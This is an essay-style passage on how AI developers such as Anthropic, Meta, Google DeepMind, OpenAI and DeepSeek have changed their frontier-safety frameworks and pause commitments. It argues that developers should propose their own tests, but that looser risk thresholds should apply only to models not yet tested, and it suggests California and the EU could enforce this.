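The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally if they approached a red line. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for severe risks, and would now consider a pause in light of what competitors were doing. The reviewers thought Anthropic's change had damaged other companies' frameworks too.

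For open-weight developers, the change to Meta's framework matters most. The reviewers judged that Meta had retreated from its earlier commitments to pause, had not disclosed its thresholds and had narrowed the risks it covered. They also credited it with giving more detail on how it identifies threats and adding provisions on loss of control.

Google DeepMind also strengthened its framework in some ways and weakened it in others. It added manipulation, misaligned behaviour and the use of models inside the company, but in effect dropped its earlier pause commitments. In April 2025, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks, preferring to deal with it through its rules for users and for model behaviour. Those rules can work on a hosted service but give little protection once weights are public, so a developer that publishes its models has more reason to track manipulation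 in its framework, as Google DeepMind does.

DeepSeek started furthest behind and tightened its position the most, going from no published framework in June to three tiers by December.

Some companies explain the weaker promises by pointing to their rivals. If one developer stops and the others continue, the world may be no safer and the most careful company loses its influence. This is a reasonable argument, but it makes a promise much less dependable. For example, imagine that a developer has five rivals, each with a 10% chance in a given year of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

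1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41

A promise that lapses when any rival misbehaves would then have a 41% chance of lapsing within a year, even though each rival is unlikely to misbehave. If several companies have the same exception, one bad release could free all of them from their promises.

Companies sometimes act more cautiously than their documents require. Anthropic, for example, weakened its promise to pause but later postponed training its next model. Outsiders cannot rely on such decisions, though, because the same executives might decide differently next time.

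### Why developers should write some of their own criteria

A developer often knows far more about its model than a regulator does. For example, OpenAI's researchers could retrain gpt-oss with the company's own methods to see what a strong attacker might achieve. An enforcement team of 38 people could not test every important model this way.

Developers can also react faster when models improve quickly. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about two months after GLM-5.2, and the newer model is much better at hacking. A company can revise a hacking test in days, while the Commission needs a formal legal procedure to change the 10^25 threshold. A fixed legal threshold could also become too strict as society's defences improve.

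These advantages explain why companies should design tests and propose limits. They are weaker reasons to let a company change a limit on its own when a valuable model has just exceeded it. Its managers then have a strong incentive to decide that the old limit was unreasonable, and they may sincerely believe it. The reviewers found that reassuring public statements by leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI differed from how the companies behaved commercially and what they wanted from legislators.

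For example, the institute that published Heron 2 with a limit of 40% on its biology test finds that Heron 3 scores 46%. Its staff conclude that the questions were too easy and that the limit should have been 50%. They could be right, since nobody can know exactly where danger begins. But they probably would not have looked for faults in the questions if Heron 3 had scored 35%.

The institute could stay free to correct its mistakes by applying any looser limit only to models it has not yet tested. Heron 3 would stay private, or go to vetted users, while biologists with no stake in the release checked the new limit. If they agreed with it, the institute could apply it to Heron 4. A stricter limit could take effect at once, because setting it too strictly would only delay a release.

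This rule would occasionally delay a harmless model by months. A company under commercial pressure could also abandon the rule unless a contract or law required the company to follow it. California could require companies to publish any looser threshold before they test the model that would benefit from it. The EU could do the same through the Code, which already requires signatories to record how and why they change their frameworks.
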